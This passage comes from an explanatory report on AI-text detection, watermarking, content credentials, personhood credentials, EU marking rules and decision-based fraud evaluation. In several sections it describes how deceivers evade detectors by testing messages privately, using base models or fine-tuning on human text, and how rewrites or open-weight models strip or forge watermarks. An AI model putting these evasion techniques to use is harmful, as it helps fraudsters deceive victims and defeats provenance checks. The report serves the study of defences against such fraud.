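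Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, measured how post-training affects detection. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings, kept only continuations about as long as the human original, and screened out garbled text from the base models. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The post-trained models also reused fewer long strings of words found in a large archive of human text, so the difference doesn't depend on the detectors alone.

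*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. When the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3-8B continued human-written openings, Pangram rated the base model's text 98.8% likely to be human on average, compared with 17.1% for the instruction-trained model's text.

Results with base models give some support to the view that detection cannot be made reliable. Base models are trained only to predict human text, and the leading detectors mostly fail to recognise their output. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 still mostly failed to do so, and flagged larger base models less often.

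But a detector can miss text that differs greatly from human writing if it wasn't trained on that kind of text. The detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), trained partly on base-model output, identified such text with 97.33% accuracy in a small test. By Garland's formula, that implies a TV of about 0.95. The failures on base models therefore seem to come at least partly from the detectors' training data, which their makers can change.

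AI text won't converge on human text automatically, but someone can train a model to write more like a person. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested detectors on AI-written social media posts. The detectors recognised all the posts from ordinary prompted models, but their accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points when the models had been further trained on human posts. A better detector might recover some of that loss. Deceivers have a strong reason to train models this way, while most companies that sell chatbots have little, since their customers want clear and helpful answers.

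Garland makes a different argument, which would hold even if AI models never improved. The original bound treats human writing as a single distribution, but a teacher has one essay by one student and usually doesn't know how that student writes. If a school promises that no student will face a false positive rate above 1%, the true positive rate is at most 1% plus the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and the writing of the student who writes most like AI. If that student's TV is 0.05, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays.

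Averaging over students doesn't remove the problem. In another of Garland's examples, 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI text. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' essays, which is at least 7.5% of all human essays.

Garland chose these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the audit gives some indication. If Pangram's true false positive rate on that collection was no higher than 0.15%, and it caught 97% of AI text, then at most about one human text in 600 came from a writer whose style is that close to AI's. The collection contained no student essays, so the share could be much higher in a class where many students write in a second language.

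### The deceiver moves second

Detection can also fail while TV is still large, because deceivers can respond to the detector. A detector can protect people only after a company releases it, and deceivers can then often test their messages on it before sending them.

These tests undermine the argument that detectors raise a deceiver's costs. In the LinkedIn example, each rejected photo used up an attempt to open an account, but a private test costs almost nothing. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written versions of a message. If a fraudster tries ten versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The fraudster then sends only a version that passed, and a recipient who runs the same detector will see no warning. The chance is probably lower in practice because versions of the same message have much in common. Still, Sadasivan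 and colleagues found that attackers who could query a detector evaded it more often than those who couldn't.

The detector's maker also has to catch up with each new AI model, as Pangram had to with GPT-5.4. A deceiver needs only one model that the detector detects poorly, which could be a privately modified one whose output the maker has never seen. The University of Florida's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026) reports that a simple change to a language model left commercial detectors "basically useless".

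However, defenders can sometimes respond after the deceiver has acted. Epoch AI notes that makers can update their detectors without notice, so a message that passes a test on Monday may fail on Friday. A platform can also keep its detector private, limit how many tests one user can run, and rescan old content after an update. If a fake review gets through in March, a detector retrained in June can still find it, and the platform can remove it before more customers read it. A payment is much harder to reverse, and the money may be gone by the time an updated detector recognises the email that requested it.

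## The case for proving where content came from

Provenance is a record of where content came from. Its supporters would rather record the source while the content is being made than use a detector to guess it later.

Watermarks and signed records show where content came from. A tax office or another trusted body can issue a credential showing that a real person is behind an account.

### How a text watermark works

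Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The example below treats every token as a whole word. At many points in a text, several next words would do equally well, and a random number settles the choice. A watermark uses these choices to leave a pattern. In one simple design:

1. The model works out the probability of each possible next word as usual. After "Please pay the attached", it might give "invoice" 60% and "bill" 40%.
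2. A secret key, combined with the last few words, splits the whole vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The split looks random and changes at every word, so "bill" may be favoured here and unfavoured in the next sentence.
3. The model gives favoured words extra weight. If it triples the weight of "bill" alone, that word's chance rises from 40% to 1.2 / (0.6 + 1.2), or about 67%. If both words are in the same half, their chances don't change.
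4. Later, a checker who holds the key repeats the splits and counts how many words came from the favoured half. The checker needs neither the model nor the user's instructions.

Suppose the text has 200 words. A person writing without the key would pick a favoured word about half the time, so the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.07. The checker finds 130. The z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected one, is:

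*z* = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.24

A text written without the key would reach 130 or more only about once in 75,000 times.

This watermark would produce a count of 130 if 120 of the 200 words were free choices, evenly balanced between the halves. Tripling the weights of favoured words would make about 90 of those 120 favoured. Only one word would fit in each of the other 80 places, so those words would split evenly and add another 40.

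Claude's watermark works a little differently. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words. Anthropic compares it to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same, but anyone who knows pi can later tell from the list of moves that it was used. In Claude's case, the key and the preceding words replace the digits of pi. The sequence of word choices fits the key, but no word becomes more common over many texts.

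Google DeepMind watermarked some of its Gemini model's responses to test whether watermarks make AI writing worse, as some critics feared. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

A watermark is less prone to false accusations than a detector. The false positive rate follows from the arithmetic of the key, so a stiff business letter or an essay in a second language is no more likely to match than any other human text, as long as the checker counts repeated phrases only once. For anyone with the key, a watermark also keeps human and AI text far apart by the measure used in the Sadasivan bound, even if readers see no difference.

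A match shows fairly little. Anthropic says a match can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The absence of a match shows even less, because the text could come from another company's model. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* adds that someone could have Claude write a piece and then swap enough words to remove the mark.

### How watermarks fail

Short messages contain too few words for the checker to work reliably. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags any text with a z-score above about 2.33. A 50-word email with the same 65% share of favoured words would have an average z-score of only 2.1, so the checker would miss it more often than not. Factual text is also harder to detect because fewer of its words are free choices. If only 40 of the 200 words in the example were free choices, the expected count of favoured words would be 110 and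 the z-score 1.4.

Editing makes a text watermark much harder to detect. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's checker catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when its target false positive rate is 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

If the scores follow a bell curve, this means the average fell from about 3.2 standard deviations to about 1.4, so changing 25% of the words destroyed more than half of the signal. This is probably because each word's split depends on the words before it, so changing one word also spoils the check on the next few. If it spoiled the next two, a word would keep its signal only when it and the two words before it were unchanged, which would leave about 42% of the signal (0.75³). OpenAI's figures imply a similar share, about 44% (1.4 / 3.2).

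A complete rewrite removes the watermark. Anthropic replies that it is debatable whether the rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is fair when a person rewrites the text, but another AI model that doesn't watermark its output can also do the rewriting.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger problem for watermarking. Whoever runs such a model controls how it picks words, so they can leave the watermark out. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) points out that individuals can also retrain these models. Even if the law requires developers to add a mark, it can't easily make fraudsters keep it.

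Forgery is the opposite problem. Puccetti finds a trade-off between watermarks that survive editing and watermarks that nobody can forge. If a watermark survives small changes, someone can alter a few words of a harmless AI-written text to make it libellous, and the mark will still point to the AI company. A digital signature prevents this because any change to the text invalidates it, but anyone can delete the signature.

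Checking also depends on the AI companies. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, only the provider that holds the secret key can run its test, and nobody can confirm the result independently. Puccetti proposes a central service that would pass each text to every participating provider. This would be convenient, but false positives would add up. If ten providers each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their errors were independent, the service would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of human texts. To bring the total back to 1%, each provider would have to lower its false positive rate to about 0.1%, and would then need longer texts to catch the same share of AI writing.

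### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records attached to a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, develops the open standard for them, which works roughly like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator computes a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the file's contents change.
2. It writes a record containing the fingerprint and a statement of what happened, for example that an AI model created the image or that an editor cropped it.
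3. It signs the record with a private key. A certificate links that key to a company or device.
4. The reader's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature and the certificate. If anyone has altered the file or the record without signing the change, the check fails.

C2PA (2025) says it built the system on existing standards where it could, including X.509 certificates, the kind that secure websites use. Version 2.4 of the standard came out in April 2026. It added support for more file formats, new kinds of statement and a new way of encoding the records, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Decision-Security Problem*.

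A valid credential shows that the holder of a particular key made the credential's statements about this exact file. That is much stronger evidence than a watermark, because a forger would have to steal a key, get a certificate under false pretences or break the cryptography. The statements can still mislead. For example, a camera that signs its photographs would also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

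The main weakness of credentials is that they are easily lost. OpenAI lists causes including uploads, screenshots, resizing and changes of file format. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures this as durability, the probability that a checker can still recover a signal after a file has been shared in the usual way, given that the signal was there at the start. If each repost had an independent 50% chance of keeping the credential, only one file in eight would still have it after three reposts.

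Credentials therefore need support from toolmakers, certificate issuers, platforms and the software readers use. Puccetti notes that the signed records fit only in richer file formats, so an invoice sent as a PDF could carry one, but not the same words pasted into a plain email.

Combining credentials with watermarks helps, since a watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys the credential. But Puccetti warns that someone could remove the credential and then alter the text, and the remaining watermark would make the altered version appear to come from the original source. Jia and colleagues add that regenerating an image with another model may destroy both the credential and the watermark.

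### Personhood credentials

A fraudster who posts hundreds of fake reviews from different accounts can defeat both detectors and watermarks by keeping each review short. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues take a different approach in *Personhood credentials* (2024), and ask whether each account belongs to a separate person. They set two requirements:

- An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential.
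- The person can use it under a different pseudonym at every service, and neither the services nor the issuer can link those pseudonyms, even if they work together.

A tax authority, for instance, could give everyone with a tax number one credential. When the holder joins a review site, software on their phone creates a pseudonym for that site and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the holder has a valid credential without revealing which one. If the holder tries to open a second account, the software produces the same pseudonym and the site can refuse, so a banned user can't simply return under a new name. The holder's pseudonyms at different sites are unrelated.

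Someone who wanted 300 accounts on the review site would then need 300 people's credentials. They might be able to buy or rent these, but that costs far more than creating email addresses. If the site accepted credentials from five issuers, though, one person might be able to open five accounts.

The scheme relies on AI being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or to break modern cryptography. Adler and colleagues made those assumptions about the AI of 2024, so anyone building such a system now would have to recheck them. The scheme also needs trustworthy issuers and services willing to accept the credentials. Adler and colleagues warn that people without a credential could lose access to services, and that issuers and platforms could gain too much power.

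A personhood credential doesn't show who wrote a post, because its holder can paste in AI text or let an AI agent use the account. It also offers little protection against payment fraud, because a fraudster seeking $50,000 needs only one convincing account and may be willing to use their own credential under a pseudonym.

### Can honest sources prove themselves?

Supporters of provenance have a good reply to most of these failures. If honest sources can prove where their content came from, readers can trust what carries proof and be wary of the rest, even when some deceivers don't mark their content.

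Whether this works depends on how many honest sources take part. Suppose that 1% of files are deceptive, that no deceptive file has a valid credential, and that a share *c* of honest files has one. The chance that an unmarked file is deceptive is then:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − *c*))

| Honest files with a credential | Chance that an unmarked file is deceptive |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
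| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |

Even when half of all honest files carry credentials, a missing credential is very weak evidence of deception. Treating every file without credentials as suspect is like using a detector whose false positive rate is the share of honest files that lack them. In the 90% row, that rate is 10%. Those wrongly suspected would include people with old cameras, people whose platform strips credentials, and witnesses who remove them for their own safety.

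The reply is more convincing when the recipient knows that a particular sender always signs what it sends. The forged ServiceNow invoice from August 2026 would have failed if ServiceNow had signed every invoice and a customer's payment software had refused unsigned ones in ServiceNow's name, even if no other company used credentials.

The software would still have to check who signed. The fraudster in that campaign had registered a web domain for replies, and might also have obtained a valid certificate for a company name of their own. A tick next to the word "signed" would then wrongly reassure the clerk. To protect the customer, the software has to match the signature to the supplier the customer already knows, and a rule has to stop payment when they don't match.

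### How far law and practice rely on marking

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring marks on AI-generated content. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Under Article 50(4), those who use the systems must label deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers a voluntary way to meet both duties. The law firm Reed Smith sets out the main dates.

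| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 8–9 July 2026 | The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, find the code adequate |
| 2 August 2026 | Labelling duties begin, as do marking duties for new AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duties reach systems already on the market before August |
| 2 February 2027 | Deadline for providers to make watermark detection work across companies |

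All but the last of these dates have passed. Providers that don't mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. The European Commission counts 103 for the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, isn't on the list. The legal duty applies whether or not a company signs, but those that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply.

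Companies are applying the rules unevenly. Anthropic is watermarking text from new Claude models worldwide, because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI chose to start with the EU. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reported in October that OpenAI would mark eligible text there from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex within weeks, and that business customers elsewhere could opt in. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and it is giving researchers access to the checker first. So the recipient of a suspicious email may be unable to check it for a watermark, even if it has one.

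Companies cooperate more on images and audio. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners on SynthID, Google's family of watermarks.

Reed Smith reports that the Commission's final guidelines exclude short outputs, translations and source code from the marking duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said watermarks harm quality only in very short texts and the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many phishing emails and most fake reviews are shorter than that, so the exemptions matter a great deal for deception.

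The law also treats marks and visible labels differently. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, observes that a publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a label, while Claude's watermark can flag text that Claude only proofread. The labelling duty has an exception for text under human editorial control. Flagged proofreading is probably uncommon, since Anthropic says that light corrections usually leave too few of Claude's own words for the mark to register. The mismatch is clearer for translations, which the guidelines exempt but Claude marks in full because it chooses every word. A genuine plea for help would therefore carry a mark if Claude had translated it.

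Visible disclosure depends on the people with the most to lose from it. Uuk's newsletter cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. A political campaign that uses AI in its videos therefore has a reason not to disclose it. The AI company can avoid this problem by automatically adding a watermark, as long as the campaign uses a model that has one and the platform checks for it.

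### Origin and truth

Advocates of provenance concede that a record of origin doesn't show that content is true. Under the technical specification in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the standard checks only that a record is valid, belongs to the file and hasn't been tampered with, not whether its statements are true. Jia and colleagues hold that a valid record can support a file's chain of custody without establishing that the event in the picture took place. The record may also leave out the disputed edit.

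A real supplier can likewise send a correctly signed invoice for work it never did. The signature would help an investigator trace the supplier afterwards, but it would give the clerk no reason to withhold payment.

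## The case for measuring decisions instead of content

A clerk who pays a correctly signed invoice for work that never happened still loses the money. Ho and colleagues at the Vector Institute argue that evaluations should measure such losses directly. They study interactive impersonation, in which someone poses as another person in a video call, voice call or targeted message to make the recipient act. A defence has to stop the harmful action while letting honest requests through.

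### Two gaps between a good score and a prevented fraud

A company might buy a deepfake detector because it scored 99% on a benchmark. Ho and colleagues give two reasons why that score doesn't show that the detector will protect the company's payments.

One gap is external validity, which is whether a test result carries over to real use. Video detectors have looked for seams where software has blended a face into a frame, telltale patterns in an image's frequencies, flicker between frames, and unnatural blinking or a missing pulse. Newer generators weaken all of these clues. Some, for instance, create the whole frame at once, which leaves no seam. Video-calling software also compresses its pictures, which can remove the clues detectors need. A new generator and a poor connection can hurt a detector at the same time, and a score on clean clips from older generators doesn't measure that combined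 effect.

The other gap is consequential validity, which is whether a correct detection leads to prevention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 95% of fake calls, 80% of its warnings arrive before the employee sends the money, and employees heed 60% of those. The warnings stop 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46%, of attacks. A perfect detector would raise that to only 48%, while getting employees to heed 90% of the timely warnings would raise it to 68% with the same detector. A benchmark of video clips measures only the first of these three factors, the detection rate.

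### The scenario

A detector benchmark labels each clip real or synthetic. Ho and colleagues would replace the clip with a five-part scenario. Here is how the email fraud of August 2026 might look as a scenario, with an invented end condition.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Channel | Email |
| Roles | A fraudster posing as the chief executive, and an accounts clerk |
| Requested action | A bank transfer of nearly $50,000 |
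| Decision point | The moment at which the clerk can complete the transfer |
| End condition | The clerk pays or refuses, or five working days pass |

Test designers also record whether the scenario is an attack, what the defence may do (raise an alert, block the message, ask for verification or refer it to someone) and the outcome. Each attack needs a benign counterpart with similar surface features, such as a real chief executive who urgently needs a real invoice paid. Otherwise a defence could score well by treating every urgent email as an attack.

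The defence can use any evidence it likes, including a detector's verdict on the media. Ho and colleagues suggest three further kinds of evidence, all from the interaction:

- Act validity is whether the speaker has the identity and authority they claim. If independent records contradict the claim, it is invalid. If nobody checks it, or the speaker refuses a check, it remains unverified.
- Conversational coherence is whether the exchange fits its history and the organisation's normal procedures. The proposed warning sign is two different kinds of oddity, such as a contradiction and a request to skip the usual form, or any attempt to avoid verification.
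- Influence patterns are pressure tactics such as urgency and appeals to authority. Any one of them is common in honest business, so the proposed rule requires at least two that occur together and intensify.

A caller who refuses a callback could trigger all three, so adding them into a score would count the same behaviour more than once. They can also conflict, since an executive whose identity the clerk has verified may really be in a hurry.

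### The measures, worked through one trial

Ho and colleagues propose these measures:

- The attack prevention rate is the share of attack scenarios in which the recipient doesn't complete the harmful action.
- The benign pass-through rate is the share of honest scenarios that proceed without unnecessary intervention.
- The gain over control is the attack prevention rate with the defence minus the rate without it.
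- Precision at a stated base rate is the share of interventions that fall on real attacks, calculated for a given frequency of attacks. The evaluator first sets the defence to reach a chosen attack prevention rate.
- The decision margin is the time of the decision minus the time of the intervention. It is positive if the defence acted first.

Suppose a company tests warning software on one group of its accounts clerks, using 200 simulated attacks and 200 matched honest requests. A comparable group faces the same scenarios without the software. The results are invented.

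| Attacks, with the software | Clerk refused | Clerk paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning came before the decision | 134 | 26 | 160 |
| Warning came after the clerk had paid | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| No warning | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Without the software, clerks refused 60 of the 200 attacks. The software interrupted 10 of the 200 honest requests. The measures are then:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
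|---|---|---|
| Attack prevention rate | 140 / 200 | 70% |
| Attack prevention rate without the software | 60 / 200 | 30% |
| Gain over control | 70% − 30% | 40 points |
| Benign pass-through rate | 190 / 200 | 95% |
| Precision within the trial | 180 / (180 + 10) | 95% |
| Precision at a 0.1% base rate | (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) | 1.8% |
| Warnings with a positive decision margin | 160 / 180 | 89% |

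A detector benchmark would have scored the software at 90%, because it recognised 180 of the 200 attacks. The attack prevention rate is only 70%, or 140 attacks, because some warnings came too late and clerks ignored others. Clerks refused 134 payments after a timely warning, but they would have refused some of those without it. Judging by the control group, clerks would have refused about 60 of the 200 attacks without the software, so it prevented about 80 frauds.

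If a clerk sends a payment at 10:12, a warning at 10:09 has a margin of three minutes, and a warning at 10:20 has a margin of minus eight minutes. Three minutes is long enough to read a warning, but perhaps not to reach a chief executive on a plane. The margin has to be long enough for whatever check the warning recommends.

Ho and colleagues want results to come with uncertainty estimates. If the 400 scenarios were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points either way for the attack prevention rate, 9 for the gain and 3 for the benign pass-through rate. Those 3 points have a large effect on precision. At a 0.1% base rate, precision would be 1.1% with a benign pass-through rate of 92%, and 4.3% with a rate of 98%. A trial would need about 3,000 honest scenarios to show with the same confidence that a defence lets through at least 99.9% of honest requests, even if the defence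 interrupted none of them, which makes a convincing trial with human participants expensive.

### How often an intervention is right

The base-rate problem from the essay example also affects interventions. Ho and colleagues work through a hypothetical deployment of 100,000 interactions. In every row, the defence prevents 90% of attacks. For simplicity, they assume that it intervenes once in each attack it prevents and never in the attacks it fails to prevent.

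| Base rate | Attacks | Attacks prevented | Benign pass-through | Honest interactions interrupted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 99% | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 99% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 99.9% | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 99% | 1,000 | 0.9% |

With a base rate of 0.1% and a benign pass-through rate of 99%, the defence raises about eleven false alarms for every attack it stops. In 100,000 calls, that is 999 false alarms and 90 attacks stopped. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If staff made a five-minute callback each time, the false alarms would take up about 83 hours. A company could reasonably accept that to stop 90 attempts to steal nearly $50,000 each, but it would be much less willing to have the software cut off 999 honest calls.

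A company can improve precision by checking only the interactions that matter most. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 interactions involve a request for a large payment, and all 100 attacks are among them. The base rate among those requests is 5%. The same defence would stop 90 attacks and interrupt 19 honest requests, for a precision of about 83%.

This assumes that 99% of honest payment requests would still pass, which may be too generous because they look more like fraud than ordinary messages do. A trial can have the opposite problem if its designers choose difficult honest requests, because the benign pass-through rate will then be lower than it would be on normal traffic. Ho and colleagues therefore say that precision should be calculated from a benign pass-through rate measured on, or adjusted to, the traffic the defence will see. They also want precision reported for a plausible range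 of base rates, since nobody knows the exact one.

### Running the trial

Ho and colleagues recommend testing comparable scenarios under four conditions: no automated defence, a media detector alone, analysis of the interaction alone, and both together. Comparing the first two shows what the detector adds, and comparing the detector alone with the combination shows what analysing the interaction adds to it. The four conditions don't separately test a plain rule, such as a callback for every new bank account, which would count as part of the interaction analysis. A company choosing what to buy would want that test, because the rule could provide much of the protection without any software that analyses conversations.

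The scenarios could come from three sources, and Ho and colleagues want a benchmark to combine them. Reported incidents are realistic but few, and they rarely include full transcripts. In scripted role-play, trained operators attack participants over real channels, which gives researchers control and a complete record. But participants who know they are being tested may behave differently, and hiding the attacks among routine work makes consent harder to obtain. Language models can write large numbers of scenarios, but these may miss tactics that real attackers use.

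*PreScam* (2026) offers a larger collection of reported incidents. It started from 177,989 reports made to Scam Tracker, a service of the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. It turned 11,573 of them into structured conversations, sorted into 20 categories and labelled by whether the person was scammed. The labels could help researchers select realistic attacks, including ones that failed. Researchers can't use them to calculate an attack prevention rate for the public, because people who report a scam aren't a random sample of those who receive one. They would also have to find matching honest conversations elsewhere.

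### A partial test on AI advisers

Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) present the closest working benchmark in *Beyond Detection*. They wrote 300 conversations between people looking for a home and people offering one, 240 of them scams and 60 legitimate. A language model advising the home-seeker saw each conversation one turn at a time. At each turn it chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named the weak point, if any. This could be the contact's lack of authority, their lack of control over the property, too little evidence or an unauthorised payment channel.

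The researchers had marked the message in which the contact first asked for the risky step, such as uploading documents and paying a fee, so they could check whether the adviser intervened before that message.

| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened before the risky request | Interrupted legitimate conversations | Named the right weak point when it first intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
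| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.2% | 20.8% | 31.7% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.7% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 55.4% | 20.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 1.7% | 84.4% |

None of the models ever endorsed the harmful request. A test that counted only bad advice would have given a perfect score to Qwen, which gave no warning in any of the 240 scams.

The results also show that a model can detect a problem without protecting the user from it. When GPT-4.1-mini read complete transcripts, it correctly identified 31 of the 60 cases in which the contact lacked authority, but it recommended continuing in all 31.

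Newer models have replaced all five, so the scores matter less than the method. Claude's 1.7% interruption rate also comes from a small sample, one of 60 legitimate conversations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 5%. If 0.1% of conversations were scams, interrupting 1.7% of legitimate ones would mean that about 5% of Claude's interventions fell on real scams. Interrupting 5% would lower that to about 2%.

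Xu and colleagues didn't measure an attack prevention rate, because their study had no human recipient to follow or ignore the advice. The scammers' messages were also fixed in advance, so a scammer could not respond when the adviser asked for proof.

### Earlier versions in security and intelligence

Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, found that people perform differently when they evaluate a message than when they decide how to respond to it. A quiz that asks employees to spot phishing is therefore a poor substitute for seeing what they do with an email. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* measured how participants would respond to twenty phishing and twenty genuine emails, so it could count both the attacks they fell for and the genuine emails they mishandled.

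This research uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell phishing from genuine email) from their response bias (how readily they treat an email as one or the other). *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) reports that measures to reduce response bias had greater net benefit than measures to increase sensitivity. That supports measuring decisions, because someone who becomes more cautious without getting better at recognising phishing would have the same AUROC but a higher attack prevention rate. Their benign pass-through rate would show how much more genuine email they rejected.

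Security researchers have also proposed intervening when a victim is deciding whether to pay. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) links urgent demands to faster payment and recommends adding a small obstacle at the moment of payment. Because longer-running scams also exploit the time and effort a victim has already put in, the paper suggests a prompt that separates that past investment from the choice to pay again. Both measures could work without anyone knowing whether AI wrote the messages.

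Intelligence agencies have faced the problem for much longer, and their history shows why honest cases must be counted too. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) describes ten cases, collected by the historian Barton Whaley, in which one side obtained the other's military plans before an attack. Five sets of plans were deliberate fakes, and the recipients believed them all. The other five were genuine, but the recipients rejected four as fakes. In the terms of Ho and colleagues, that is an attack prevention rate of 0% and a benign pass-through rate of 20%. Ten cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that an organisation can both believe fake plans and reject genuine ones.

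Heuer gives a psychological explanation. A good deception usually confirms what the target already believes. An analyst told to be more alert will doubt whatever looks odd, which may be the true report that contradicts the deception. A general warning about deepfakes could have the same effect on a clerk, who might challenge an unusual but genuine supplier and pay the fraudster whose invoice looks routine.

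Heuer's later book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), offers a better response than general suspicion. It sets out an eight-step method for comparing rival explanations. In the sixth step, the analyst identifies the few pieces of evidence that most support the conclusion and asks what would follow if they were wrong or misleading. This is an early test of decision robustness, which is how far a decision stays correct when some of the content it rests on is deceptive.

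The test is quick to apply to the forged ServiceNow request. The apparent reasons to pay are the executive's name, the itemised invoice and the forwarded discussion. All three came in one email, and a fraudster would supply them all. If that email were fake, the clerk would have no reason left to pay. A purchase order in the company's own records would be much stronger evidence, because it wouldn't depend on the email. The clerk can work this out without deciding whether the email is fake.

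### When several people and AI tools share a decision

Many decisions pass through several hands. An AI tool may summarise incoming reports for an official who never sees the originals. Muhammad Irfan, an engineering lecturer writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, proposes decision-integrity testing for such workflows. Before an organisation uses AI in a high-risk setting, it would run an exercise with planted deceptions and check whether people and AI tools still agree on three things:

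- what is happening
- who has authority
- what action is authorised

One of Irfan's examples is a hazardous release near critical infrastructure. The organisers might add a cloned voice from an apparent official or a fabricated summary in the decision-support software. They would then see whether the organisation slows down and verifies the official's authority, or acts on the error faster.

Suppose the cloned voice orders the evacuation of the wrong district. The organisers could ask the duty officer, the dispatcher and the AI summariser the three questions before the call, after it and just before the buses leave. If the dispatcher names the wrong district and the duty officer the right one, the organisers know where the false order entered. They also have to check the answers against the truth, because all three could agree on the wrong district, and that would count as a success if the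 organisers checked only for agreement.

This fills a gap in the measures from Ho and colleagues, which record whether the buses left but not how the error reached the person who sent them. However, Irfan gives no scoring rule, so two organisations couldn't yet compare their results.

Irfan also wants organisations to change their ordinary procedures. When provenance is missing or inconsistent, they should slow the approval, have a person review it or confirm it through a separate channel (an out-of-band check). They should set explicit limits on AI agents' authority before the agents pass on instructions. They should also report incidents in which every system kept running but the workflow accepted something false. A conventional security log might show nothing wrong in such cases.

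### Objections

The framework is largely untested, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They haven't released a benchmark or shown that annotators can label the three kinds of interaction evidence consistently, or that this evidence improves on a media detector. Conversational norms also vary, so a request that sounds evasive in one workplace may be polite in another. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting benign pass-through separately for each language and setting. Checking coherence and pressure also means processing private conversations, whereas a callback can verify identity without storing them.

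These problems affect the proposed evidence more than the proposed measures. An evaluator can count completed transfers and interrupted honest requests without deciding whether a sentence was manipulative. If the three kinds of evidence were useless, the evaluator would see in the trial that adding them did not increase prevention.

Realism is a harder problem. Testing with scenarios brings back the first gap, because a defence that works in a trial may fail in real use. In the invented trial, half the cases were attacks and 95% of the warnings were right. If only 0.1% of cases were attacks, fewer than 2% of the warnings would be right. Clerks who learned that nearly every warning was false would probably start to ignore them, and the attack prevention rate would drop even though the software and the attacks hadn't changed. Hiding a few simulated attacks among months of routine work would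 give a better estimate but take far longer.

Outside a trial, the attack prevention rate is hard to calculate because a company doesn't know how many attacks it failed to notice. To improve the record, Ho and colleagues ask that incident reports state what action the attacker requested, when the recipient decided and whether anything intervened before then. Even complete reports would lack a control group, so they couldn't show what the defence contributed.

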